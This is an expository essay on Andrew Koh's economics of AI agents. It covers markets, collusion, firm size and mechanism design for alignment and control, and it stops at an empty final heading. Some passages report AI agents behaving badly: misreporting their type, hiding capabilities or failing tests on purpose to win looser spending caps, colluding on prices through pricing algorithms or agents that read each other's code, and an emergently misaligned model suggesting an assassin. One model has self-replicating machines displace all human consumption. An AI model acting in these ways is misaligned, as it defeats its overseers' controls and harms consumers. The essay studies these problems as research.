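# Andrew Koh on the economics of interacting AI agents

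## Andrew Koh and the question of AI agents in the economy

Andrew Koh is an economic theorist at Columbia University. He works on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Some of his recent work is about AI agents, which are AI systems that take a general instruction, such as to run an online shop, and then plan and act on their own, including making transactions. Economists have long had models of how people buy, sell, bargain and work for one another. Koh and his co-authors ask how much of those models still applies when software does these things on people's behalf.

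According to his job-market curriculum vitae (Koh, 2025), Koh studied economics at Cambridge, where he came first in a year of 160, then took a master's degree in mathematics at Oxford and went on to a doctorate at MIT, due for completion in June 2026. His doctoral committee was Stephen Morris, Drew Fudenberg and Daron Acemoglu at MIT and Matthew Elliott at Cambridge. In 2023 he held a winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy. Columbia University's *Arts and Sciences Welcomes 26 New Full-Time Faculty* (2026) lists him as an Assistant Professor of Economics. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) lists him at both Columbia and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All fifteen papers on his 2025 list have co-authors, so the ideas below are not his alone.

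In *Research Statement*, Koh sorts his work into two themes. The first, the economics of technology, covers mergers among technology firms, targeted advertising, automation and the regulation of risky inventions. The second, learning and dynamic games, is more abstract. It covers how people learn from one another's choices, why bank runs start, and what happens when players in a game forget where they are. A developer can decide what an AI agent remembers, and Koh names the design of artificial agents as one use for his work on forgetful players.

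### An agenda for economists

Koh brings the two themes together in *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a handbook chapter written with Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. It is the fifth chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Hadfield and Koh aim to stimulate research rather than cover the whole field, and they leave jobs and economic growth to others. The chapter is thirteen pages long before the references and proves no theorems of its own. The results it reports come from other papers, some of them Koh's, and much of the chapter consists of questions.

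Hadfield and Koh begin with markets and games, where agents shop, set prices and bargain. They then turn to organizations and ask what happens to firms when agents do much of the work inside them. The third and last part covers institutions, such as the registration and liability rules that agents might need before anyone can safely trade with them.

Hadfield and Koh refined their argument between two 2025 versions of the chapter. In the 6 September version, they gave four reasons against treating AI agents as if they were people and backed them with test scores. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, did only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic settings. In the 16 December version, they gave three reasons and dropped the scores. They were right to drop them, because a score from 2024 is very weak evidence about later models. They also thanked Kevin Bryan, the chapter's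 discussant, in the December version.

### Principals, agents and gaps in contracts

The argument uses three ideas from economics, which a kitchen renovation can illustrate. A homeowner hires a builder to refit a kitchen for a fixed price. The homeowner is the principal, and the builder is the agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Their contract specifies the cupboards, the price and the date. It does not cover the rotten joist that the builder finds behind the old sink, because nobody had thought of it and no contract could list everything that might turn up behind a wall. Economists call an agreement that cannot specify what to do in every situation an incomplete contract.

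If the builder will never see this customer again, replacing the joist would take him a day and earn him nothing, so he covers it up. Homeowners expect this and offer low prices. No single homeowner gains by offering more, since the extra money would not buy a sounder floor, and no single builder gains by doing better work for the same fee. This is an equilibrium, a situation in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour alone, even if everybody dislikes the outcome.

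Hadfield and Koh compare the designer of an AI system to the homeowner, the AI to the builder, and the reward to the contract. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a neural network so that it scores higher on a measure they choose, and that measure has gaps for the same reason the kitchen contract does. A reward that counts customers served doesn't specify how to handle a customer whose problem takes all afternoon. So although AI agents are optimizers, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They identify this with the alignment problem, where alignment means how closely an AI agent's goals match what its principal wants.

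The AI case looks harder than the kitchen example. A homeowner has a fair idea what builders want, and they share norms about decent work that fill many of the gaps in their contract. Hadfield and Koh ask later in the chapter how to build AI agents with a similar grasp of norms. A developer knows the reward as written but not what the training produced. The user then adds a second incomplete contract with an instruction such as to take $100,000 and make a million on a retail web platform, an example Hadfield and Koh borrow from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman.

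### The case against relabelling

An easy approach is to take existing economic models and replace the humans in them with AI. Hadfield and Koh see why this is appealing. Economic theory assumes that people optimize, and engineers build AI systems to optimize. Language models have also been trained on economics textbooks. In some experiments, their choices are much like those of the textbook consumer, and where they differ, they may differ in the same ways people's choices do.

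Hadfield and Koh still decline, partly because so little is known about how AI systems behave, and because what is known about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Of their arguments, economists are best placed to take up the one from equilibrium, that a slight difference between how a person and an AI agent behave can grow when many of them respond to one another. For example, two neighbouring petrol stations that undercut each other by a cent whenever they can will push the price down towards cost, while two that only match each other will keep it where it started. The resulting prices differ by a cent after one afternoon, but after a year they may differ by the whole profit margin. Hadfield and Koh do not estimate how large such effects would be for AI agents, and they note that few tests exist of how agents perform in groups.

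They also distrust the goals themselves. They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model on one narrow task, inserting security holes into computer code. The trained model then suggested that a user with marriage trouble hire an assassin. The original model did not do this, and nobody had put it in the reward.

More experiments could remove only one of these objections, the shortage of evidence. Whether AI systems have stable preferences is an empirical question, and Hadfield and Koh cite studies on both sides.

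### Do AI systems have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the case that they do. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, among them receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then had 23 language models choose between pairs of these, answering only "A" or "B", and showed the options in both orders to average out any liking for whichever came first. To the answers they fitted a standard statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

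P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time. The closer the formula comes to a system's real choices, the more those choices resemble the work of a single ranking.

The fit improved as models got larger. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random choices would make a quarter of triples circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some rankings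 were disturbing; by the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) varied details of prompts that ought not to matter. They put 180 opinion-survey questions to five leading models, sometimes reversing the order of the answer scale and sometimes asking for a number instead of words. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than people in 15 countries differ from one another on the same questions. In a second test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters, which the researchers had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. The ratings shifted on several of the values when a model had to give reasons first, or when the prompt cast it as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

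Khan and colleagues then returned to the value of human lives. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that forced a choice, but it chose "no preference" in 100% of comparisons on a five-point scale with that option in the middle.

These papers contradict each other less than they first seem to. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's answers are consistent within one question format, after averaging out order effects. Khan and colleagues measured whether the answers stay the same when the format changes, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. GPT-4o's unanimous "no preference" does not prove that it values lives equally, since this may just be the polite answer it learned in training. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Khan and colleagues allow that preferences may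 be stable in particular circumstances.

In a textbook model, one utility function describes what a person chooses, how much of one good they would give up for another, and how they respond to a reward. No single function seems to describe all three for language models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the order in which models rank 50 outcomes stays mostly stable across deployment contexts, while the exchange rates between outcomes shift by large factors. An agent that books travel needs those exchange rates to judge what a direct flight is worth. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines nearly the same task. A model that values one flight at $300 and another at $250 should prefer the second if its fare is $60 lower. Across flights, apartments and hotels, six models gave answers that persistently failed to fit any single set of values, particularly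 when the type of question changed.

How bad this is depends on the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models choosing between money sooner and more money later. Some models' choices shifted by over 20 percentage points when the framing changed, while others barely changed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) highlights a further difficulty in bargaining. An agent's actions there depend on its beliefs about the other side as well as its preferences, so an observer cannot infer its preferences from its actions alone.

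The result that should most worry an economist is that offering models outcomes they prefer did not detectably improve their work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method on seven models and found the same coherence; the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations in tasks framed as competitions. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the researchers drew from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

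The judges could recognize better work. When models were told plainly that good performance mattered, the judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time. Tying success to a harmful cause made the writing worse, so the models were not simply ignoring the prize. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences behind them work as incentives. They tested only promises made in a prompt, not rewards applied during training, which alter the model itself.

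For now this evidence favours Hadfield and Koh's caution. A utility function can predict a fair number of a language model's choices, but it may not hold in a new setting or under a new incentive. Koh's later position allows for this. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that "AI preferences" may only be shorthand for coherent behaviour. They also expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent, but the 2026 studies neither confirm nor rule out this forecast.

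### Agents since the chapter

Most of the models in these experiments are already behind the frontier, as Hadfield and Koh warned would happen. Their examples of agents in the September text were Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 to use a web browser, and Codex, which followed in May and writes software. Progress since then is usually measured by the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By January 2026, a few weeks after the chapter's December version, it was about five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the next model in the same series reached about twelve.

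Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour figure literally, because the test had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The time horizon's growth rate is better established than its level. Cotra puts the rate at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

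Twelve hours is about a day and a half of skilled work. Hadfield and Koh quoted OpenAI's description of a coming stage in which agents would spend several days acting on a user's behalf, and that stage no longer looks distant, at least for software. The twelve-hour figure is based on software engineering tasks, so it doesn't measure how well an agent negotiates or what happens when the other party is also an agent.

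## Markets and firms in which AI agents deal with one another

### When agents do the shopping

An AI agent that shops for a household works from an incomplete contract. An instruction like "Get the groceries, nothing too expensive" doesn't specify how much the household would pay for better coffee, so the agent has to guess. Hadfield and Koh describe two distortions that arise when it guesses wrong. Even if prices don't change, the household gets a worse basket, just as if it had made the mistakes itself. And when many agents err at once, their purchases shift prices, which then no longer reflect what people want. If agents overbuy oat milk, its price rises and farmers plant more oats, even though people don't want more oat milk than before.

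Wrong prices would undermine the main theoretical case for markets. According to the first welfare theorem, if a competitive equilibrium is reached under ideal conditions, no reallocation could help one person without hurting another. The theorem assumes that buyers choose what they themselves prefer.

Hadfield and Koh give conditions under which agents' mistakes have little effect on prices. Markets must be large, so that no single consumer moves a price, and the mistakes must average zero and be independent of one another. Suppose 10,000 agents each buy too much or too little, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 units. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error is 10/√10,000, or 0.1 units, and the price barely moves. If the agents all buy 10 units too many of the same brand, the average error is 10 units, however many agents there are. Even a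 correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' errors raises the standard deviation of the average error to about 3.2 units, and adding more agents hardly reduces it.

Errors in what agents buy must average zero, but an agent can estimate values without bias and still buy too much. Say a gadget costs $10 and every household values it at $8. If half the agents overestimate its value by $3 and half underestimate it by $3, their estimates are right on average, but half the households end up with a gadget worth less to them than its price.

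Independence looks like the hardest condition to meet, because people misjudge coffee in their own separate ways, whereas thousands of households may use copies of one agent. Hadfield and Koh have the same worry about firms, where copied agents could all make the same mistake and spread a small shock through the economy. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. But according to a footnote in their September version, the automated traders couldn't absorb the selling because they had less capacity to bear risk than traditional market makers. That is a different problem from copied mistakes, so the example is imperfect, and the danger from copied AI agents is still an inference from the statistics above.

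This averaging doesn't correct the individual household's basket, which is off by 10 units either way. How much such an error matters depends on how complicated the choice is. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a companion chapter in the same volume by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, compares selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small errors about each add up. The September version cites an extreme result by Annie Liang. In her model, "AI clones" search an infinite population for a partner on a person's behalf. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting only two candidates in person, even if the clones misrepresent them slightly.

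Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the welfare theorem for economies in which AI delegates choose for people. For a delegate d with principal π(d), Perrier defines the divergence D(d) = U_d − W_π(d), the gap between what the delegate pursues and the principal's welfare. Equilibrium is still efficient if the principal's budget includes the cost of this gap and if markets or institutions handle manipulation, verification and a few other things. This list of conditions is useful, but it helps less when a household cannot see its agent's errors and so cannot budget for them.

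The September version also describes a much worse failure of the price system, from a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some "mutant" machines tend to make more than one copy of themselves for each machine used up, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from machines that work as intended. A line of machines that leaves 1.1 successors per machine will outnumber a line that only replaces itself by 117 to 1 after 50 rounds. In every stable equilibrium of the model, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result is a theorem about a model, and it assumes that nobody can reliably screen out the mutants. Hadfield and Koh dropped it from the December version.

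### Mistakes that lower the price

An agent's mistakes can also help buyers. Suppose a seller with no costs faces one buyer who values a product at 10 and another who values it at 4. The seller must post a single price and picks 10, because a price of 4 would bring in only 8. Neither buyer gains anything. If the first buyer's agent mistakenly acts as if the product were worth 7, a price of 7 brings in 7 and a price of 4 still brings in 8, so the seller charges 4. The first buyer then gains 6 and the second breaks even.

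*Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) provides the general theory, a model of targeted advertising that Hadfield and Koh apply to AI agents. A designer, such as an online platform, can change what each consumer is willing to pay, at a cost, and a monopolist then sets one price for everybody. The example above, in which a valuation is lowered, belongs to an extension in the paper's online appendix. In the main model, advertising can only raise valuations, but this can also lower the price. If a third buyer who values the product at 3 is added to the example, the seller still charges 10. If advertising raises that buyer's valuation to 4, the seller cuts the price to 4, because selling three units at that price earns 12. The first buyer gains 6, and the third loses 1 by paying 4 for something worth 3.

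Dai and Koh prove that when welfare depends on consumers' original valuations, every optimal plan targets people whose valuations are just below the intended price. The designer raises their valuations exactly to that price and leaves everyone else's unchanged. A smaller increase would waste money because they still wouldn't buy, and a larger one would cost more and tempt the seller to raise the price.

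In the paper's main example, consumers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and without advertising the seller charges 0.5. Under the plan that is best for consumers, the price falls to about 0.27. The seller must still earn at least the 0.25 it could make at the old price, so about 93% of consumers have to buy, and roughly a fifth of all consumers pay more than the product is worth to them. Total consumer surplus still roughly doubles, from 0.125 to nearly 0.25 before advertising costs.

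Manipulation harms buyers when it serves the seller. In the same example, the plan that is best for the seller raises the price to about 0.82. The paper's formulas imply that everyone who values the product above about 0.18 buys it, so nearly two thirds of consumers overpay. Banning targeting would limit this harm, but Dai and Koh show that a ban cannot leave consumers better off than having no advertising. A regulator with full information could do better by allowing targeting only of people who value the product just below a chosen price, and only to raise their valuation up to that price.

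If advertising makes people enjoy a product more, their final valuations may be the fairer measure of welfare. This argument doesn't apply to AI agents, because an agent that overrates a coffee machine doesn't make its user enjoy the coffee more.

It would be unwise to rely on agents making helpful mistakes. In a large market no single agent moves the price, so each household would like its own agent to be accurate and everyone else's to err in the useful direction. Somebody therefore has to coordinate the errors, and it matters a great deal who does. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent is convenient and has better data, but it may steer purchases in the platform's interest. A user's own agent is more loyal, though the platform may slow it down or shut it out.

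### Agents across the table

When both sides use agents, each side's choice of agent becomes strategic. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out long ago that a person can gain by sending a negotiator who wants a deal less than they do. Few people can hire a human with the right temperament, but anyone could in theory give an AI agent whatever preferences they choose. Hadfield and Koh suggest studying this as a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They warn of a "race to the bottom" in which the gains from trade disappear, but they don't solve the game.

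Whether the race does any harm depends on what the principals choose, and if they choose patience, it may do none. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model, two sides take turns proposing how to split 100, and each discounts a delay of one round by a factor δ. The side that moves first gets a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own factor and δ₂ is the other side's. If both factors are 0.9, it gets about 53. If it sends a more patient agent, with a factor of 0.99, it gets about 92. Once the other side sends an equally patient agent, the split returns to about 50, and they still agree at once. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to be patient bargainers anyway, because they are limited by computing power rather than time.

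Stubbornness is more dangerous. If each side sends an agent that insists on 60 of the 100, there is no deal and both get nothing. This isn't an equilibrium, since either side would gain by switching to an agent that accepts 40. But each side may have to choose without knowing what the other has chosen. Suppose each can send either the stubborn agent or a flexible one, and two flexible agents split the money equally. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side picks the stubborn agent 20% of the time, and 4% of deals collapse. If the stubborn agent insists on 90 instead, each side picks it 80% of the time, and 64% of deals collapse. So the freedom to design extreme preferences, which distinguishes AI agents from human negotiators here, can be costly.

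Experiments have so far tested only parts of this. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Deng and colleagues, who had language models bargain and found that the models roughly followed Rubinstein's predictions. In the September version, they add that Zhu and colleagues found "large disparities" in the deals different agents obtained, which suggests that people with weaker agents could systematically pay more. They also report that Akata and colleagues' language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed to coordinate in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but disagree on where, and which they could solve by taking turns. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and a two-player game is very different from a market.

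A market can work badly even if every agent does its job. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an agent can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, each applicant has reason to send hundreds, and employers then struggle to find the right person.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Sellers have used pricing algorithms for years, so there is evidence from real markets. Hadfield and Koh call it "remarkable" that independent algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to. Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024) found this in simulated markets, and Assad and colleagues (2024) found evidence of it in German petrol retailing, where stations began to adopt algorithmic pricing in 2017.

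Textbooks explain collusion by the threat of a price war. Suppose two fuel stations each earn 50 a day at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn 90 for a day, but if the other then cuts its price for good, both earn 20 a day from then on. Undercutting gains 40 once and loses 30 every day after that, so a station that cares enough about future profit keeps its price high.

Algorithms may reach the same price without any such threat. Abada and Lambin (2023) suggest that this happens because they explore too little. An algorithm that learns by trial and error might try a lower price on a bad day, earn little, and rarely try it again. If its rival does the same, both settle on a high price because neither has tested the alternative enough. Dou and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem among simulated traders, where the algorithms learned from random noise to avoid aggressive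 trades that would have been profitable.

The two explanations require different remedies. Abada and Lambin found that forcing algorithms to explore pushes prices back towards the competitive level. That should work against a learning trap, but if a credible threat of a price war is keeping prices high, they would stay high however much the algorithms explored, since exploring would show that undercutting is unprofitable. A regulator who sees only high prices can't tell which explanation applies. Hadfield and Koh ask for an account of collusion that doesn't depend on the details of the algorithm. Regulators would need such an account if sellers keep changing their software.

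Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of "backdoor" collusion, in which a developer sells competing shops agents that are good at keeping prices high together. The shops would have good reason to buy them, though Hadfield and Koh cite no case of this happening.

### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike human negotiators, who can't inspect each other's minds, software agents may be able to inspect each other's programs. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this changes the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

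Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's before it acts. Both submit the same one: "If your program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player earns at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, and it requires no repeated play, reputation or court.

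Comparing text is brittle because one stray space in the code turns cooperation into defection. Researchers such as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since studied agents that simulate each other instead. Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Two agents built on neural networks could verify that they are copies of the same model, but they couldn't work out what a different model will do by reading its billions of numerical parameters.

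Cooperation among agents can also be bad for everyone else. Two shops that compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma too, and the same program would let them keep prices high from the first day.

### Larger firms or smaller ones

Economists since Ronald Coase have explained the size of firms by the cost of coordination. Monopoly profits give firms a reason to keep growing, but as they grow, it gets harder to pass on knowledge and make sure that everyone works. Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits come from human nature. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. A firm can also easily copy what one agent has learned to all the others. "Data-Driven Automation", Koh's paper with Maryam Farboodi and Anchi Xia, models how data from one task can help automate others. According to Koh, it finds that the market may automate too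 fast or too slowly.

Firms might grow suddenly. *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (2023), by Jun Chen, Matthew Elliott and Koh, models a firm as a bundle of capabilities, such as logistics or processing large amounts of data. Each market values certain capabilities, and the firm with more of them competes better there. Firms can merge, spin off parts of themselves or acquire capabilities that nobody holds yet, and an industry is stable when no such move is profitable. As markets come to value more of the same capabilities, the largest firm in every stable industry structure jumps in size.

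Random networks offer an analogy for why the change would be a jump. If points in a large random network average 0.9 links each, they form only small clusters. At an average of 1.5 links, about 58% of the points belong to one giant cluster. Similarly, a little more overlap between markets might connect many profitable mergers into one.

Hadfield and Koh expect AI to push the economy towards this point. In the December version, they attribute the jump to falling organizational costs. In the September version, they also mention the growing overlap between markets, which is the cause Koh gives in his own summary of the paper. The difference matters for forecasts because falling organizational costs alone may not cause the jump. They also write in the September version that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

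Coase's argument also works in the other direction. A firm makes a part itself if coordinating its own staff costs less than dealing with a supplier, and AI agents should make both cheaper. Suppose coordination costs 20 inside the firm and 15 in the market. If AI halves both, the firm still buys the part. If the inside cost falls to 5 and the market cost only to 10, it starts making the part. Shahidi and colleagues emphasize the costs of using markets, such as finding prices and writing contracts. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts a shift towards small specialized producers where knowledge changes quickly, customers can switch systems cheaply and common technical standards are feasible, though the companies supplying the models and computing power may become very large. Hadfield and Koh's case for bigger firms depends on which cost falls faster, and nobody has yet measured that.

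### Why the changes may come slowly

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, his published comment on the chapter, the University of Toronto economist Kevin Bryan (2025) praises its account of what agents could do but argues that they will do far less, perhaps for many years. He lists five hurdles, from easiest to hardest. People must explain the task to the agent and make sure it really tries to do it. The agent must then succeed among other agents, get information and help from people, and get permission from partners, customers and regulators. Bryan assumes for the sake of argument that engineers will clear the first two.

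He compares the situation to farming in 1885, when electric light and the motor car were new. A farmer could easily imagine a brighter kitchen and a faster trip to market, but the large gains came from tractors and electric water pumps, which many farms still lacked thirty years later. Tractors needed new ploughs, local dealers, mechanics, bigger farms and grain silos before they paid off.

AI agents that buy parts for a carmaker would face similar delays. Workers may hide information from the agent to protect their jobs, and managers whose careers depend on its choice will try to influence it. An agent could negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers far more contingencies than today's contracts do, but Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether a person should be liable for a text nobody can read.

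Hadfield and Koh have a partial answer. They ask what happens if agents spread, and they don't predict when that will happen. Much of their chapter is also about Bryan's third hurdle, how agents fare among other agents. And some of the effects they describe require no reorganization. A petrol station can install a pricing algorithm as easily as Bryan's farmer could replace a gas lamp, and the German evidence suggests that this was enough to affect competition.

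Faster progress in AI doesn't settle the dispute, because it helps mainly with the two hurdles that Bryan already assumes have been overcome. His objection is strongest against the predictions about firm size. Companies that merge to combine their capabilities have to change their management, contracts and often their legal structure, but the model of sudden growth compares stable industry structures without accounting for the time it takes to move between them.

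## Incentives for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown

A shop that uses an AI agent to order its stock has to decide how much the agent may spend. The right limit depends on whether the agent tends to overspend and how large an order it can handle, but even the agent's developer may not know these things. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann and colleagues work out what rules to set without that knowledge. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from the behaviour somebody wants and works back to rules that make it worthwhile. The usual example is two children sharing a cake. If one cuts and the other chooses first, the cutter has good reason to cut evenly, and a parent doesn't need to know how greedy either child is.

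The paper, a preliminary draft, contains theorems and worked examples but no experiments on AI systems.

### Honesty and obedience

Bergemann and colleagues describe an AI agent by its "type", which combines what it prefers, which actions it can take, and what it believes and can find out about the world. The agent knows its type, which is hidden from the designer. The designer first commits to a mechanism, meaning a set of rules, rewards and permissions. The agent then reports a type, learns more about its situation and acts. Its payoff is what it gets from the action plus any reward the mechanism attaches. Besides statements, test results and records of past work count as reports, because developers can base an agent's permissions on them.

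Bidders in an auction only need to be honest, because the auctioneer hands over the goods. An AI agent takes the action itself, so it must also be obedient, and rules that secure honesty and obedience separately may not secure both together. Suppose the shop needs an amount of stock θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent learns θ only after reporting. Its payoff from ordering an amount a is −(a − θ − b)², where its bias b is how much more than θ it would like to order.

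If the shop knew the agent's bias b, it could deduct 2b points per unit ordered, and the agent would then order exactly θ. Since the shop doesn't know b, it asks the agent to report it. An agent that reports a bias of 0.1 loses 0.2 points per unit, and one that reports 0.4 loses 0.8. Each also receives a fixed bonus equal to the average deduction it would face if it always ordered θ. An agent that reported honestly would then order θ, and an agent that was sure to order θ would gain nothing by lying. But an agent with a bias of 0.4 can report 0.1 and then order 0.3 too much, which leaves it 0.09 points better off than if it had reported honestly.

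If the shop raised the bonus for reporting 0.4, lying would become more attractive to an agent with a bias of 0.1, which already gains 0.09 by reporting 0.4 and ordering too little. Bergemann and colleagues turn this into a general test. If some types could gain in total by swapping reports in a circle and then each acting as it pleased, no set of bonuses can keep them all honest.

This circular problem goes away if one type can't pass for the other. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. For example, only an agent that can handle large orders can pass a test of that ability, though it can also fail on purpose. If the agent with the bias of 0.4 is the more capable one, the shop can pay it slightly more than 0.09 extra for passing the test, and the weaker agent can't collect the money by lying. Both agents then report honestly and order what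 the shop needs, as far as they are able.

The paper's revelation principle narrows a designer's search for better combinations of tests, interviews and bonuses. A simple scheme can produce any outcome that a complicated one can. In the simple scheme, the agent reports its type, the mechanism specifies what it should do in each circumstance, and the agent does best by telling the truth and following the instructions. The proof builds the simple scheme by having the mechanism simulate how each type would act in the complicated one. If an agent could gain by lying in the simple scheme, it could also have gained by imitating another type in the complicated one.

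### Setting a spending limit

A shop may be able to offer only permissions. In the model, a permission is a reward schedule that assigns zero to allowed actions and minus infinity to forbidden ones. Bergemann and colleagues focus on caps, which set the highest action an agent may take.

Let the shop's loss be the squared distance between the order and θ, and let the agent's bias be 0.25. If the shop ignores the agent and always orders 1/2, its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent has full freedom, it always orders 0.25 too much, and the loss is about 0.063. So an agent known to overspend is still better than none, because it knows what the shop needs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that, more generally, it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI, while delegating everything requires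 near-perfect alignment.

The best cap is 1 − b, here 0.75, which cuts the loss to about 0.042. The agent orders θ + 0.25 when θ is below 0.5, and 0.75 otherwise. When the shop's need is between 0.5 and 1, it averages 0.75, so the cap is right on average when it binds.

Now suppose the shop doesn't know which of two equally likely agents it has. (The paper solves the problem for a continuous range of types, but two are enough to show the difficulty.) The weaker agent can order at most 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1. The abler one can order up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. Their ideal caps are 0.8 and 0.6, so the abler agent gains by posing as the weaker one. With only permissions to offer, the shop does best to ignore the test and set a single cap of

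1 − √((0.1² + 0.4²)/2) ≈ 0.71.

Its expected loss is about 0.047, compared with 0.042 if it could tell the agents apart.

If the biases are reversed, the ideal caps are 0.6 for the weaker agent and 0.9 for the abler one. The weaker agent prefers the looser cap but can't pass the test, and the abler agent has no reason to fail it. The shop's loss is 0.042, as low as if it had known each agent's type from the start.

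So the value of a capability test depends on whether more capable AI systems are better or worse aligned, which is an empirical question. Bergemann and colleagues also solve mixed cases. If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best rule gives a middle group of agents the same cap and allows more to those that prove themselves very capable. The bad case is also less hopeless than it looks, because it assumes that the shop can't pay agents for passing the test, which it did in the example above.

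### What alignment and interpretability are worth

In the next example, every agent can take any action, so a test of ability reveals nothing about bias. The designer knows only the average bias b̄ that a training method produces and the variance σ² around it. Bergemann and colleagues measure alignment by how low the average is and interpretability by how low the variance is, on the grounds that studying a model narrows down how biased it might be. As long as no possible bias exceeds the resulting cap, the best rule is a single cap of

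1 − √(b̄² + σ²).

Alignment and interpretability are substitutes in setting this cap. The cap should be 0.75 when the bias is known to be 0.25, and also when the bias has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

Better alignment and less uncertainty about the agent's bias are complements in value, however, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its average. If the average is 0.3, removing this uncertainty reduces the human's loss by 0.0009. If the average is 0.1, it reduces the loss by 0.0068, more than seven times as much. This is because a better-aligned agent gets a looser cap, and uncertainty about its bias matters more when it has more freedom.

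The cap also affects which training method the designer should choose. Without a cap, squared average bias and variance add to the loss one for one. With a cap, the designer in the paper's example accepts more variance to lower the average bias, because the cap limits the damage from the most biased agents.

Less uncertainty can even be harmful in this model. At an average bias of 0.4, removing the same uncertainty raises the loss from 0.073 to 0.075, because the cap was already restraining the more biased agent while the less biased one used its freedom well. This result compares training methods whose results vary more or less, and isn't an argument against studying AI systems. Someone who studies a finished model may learn its actual bias and can then set the cap to match, which lowers the loss to 0.069 in this example.

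### Scoring one agent against another

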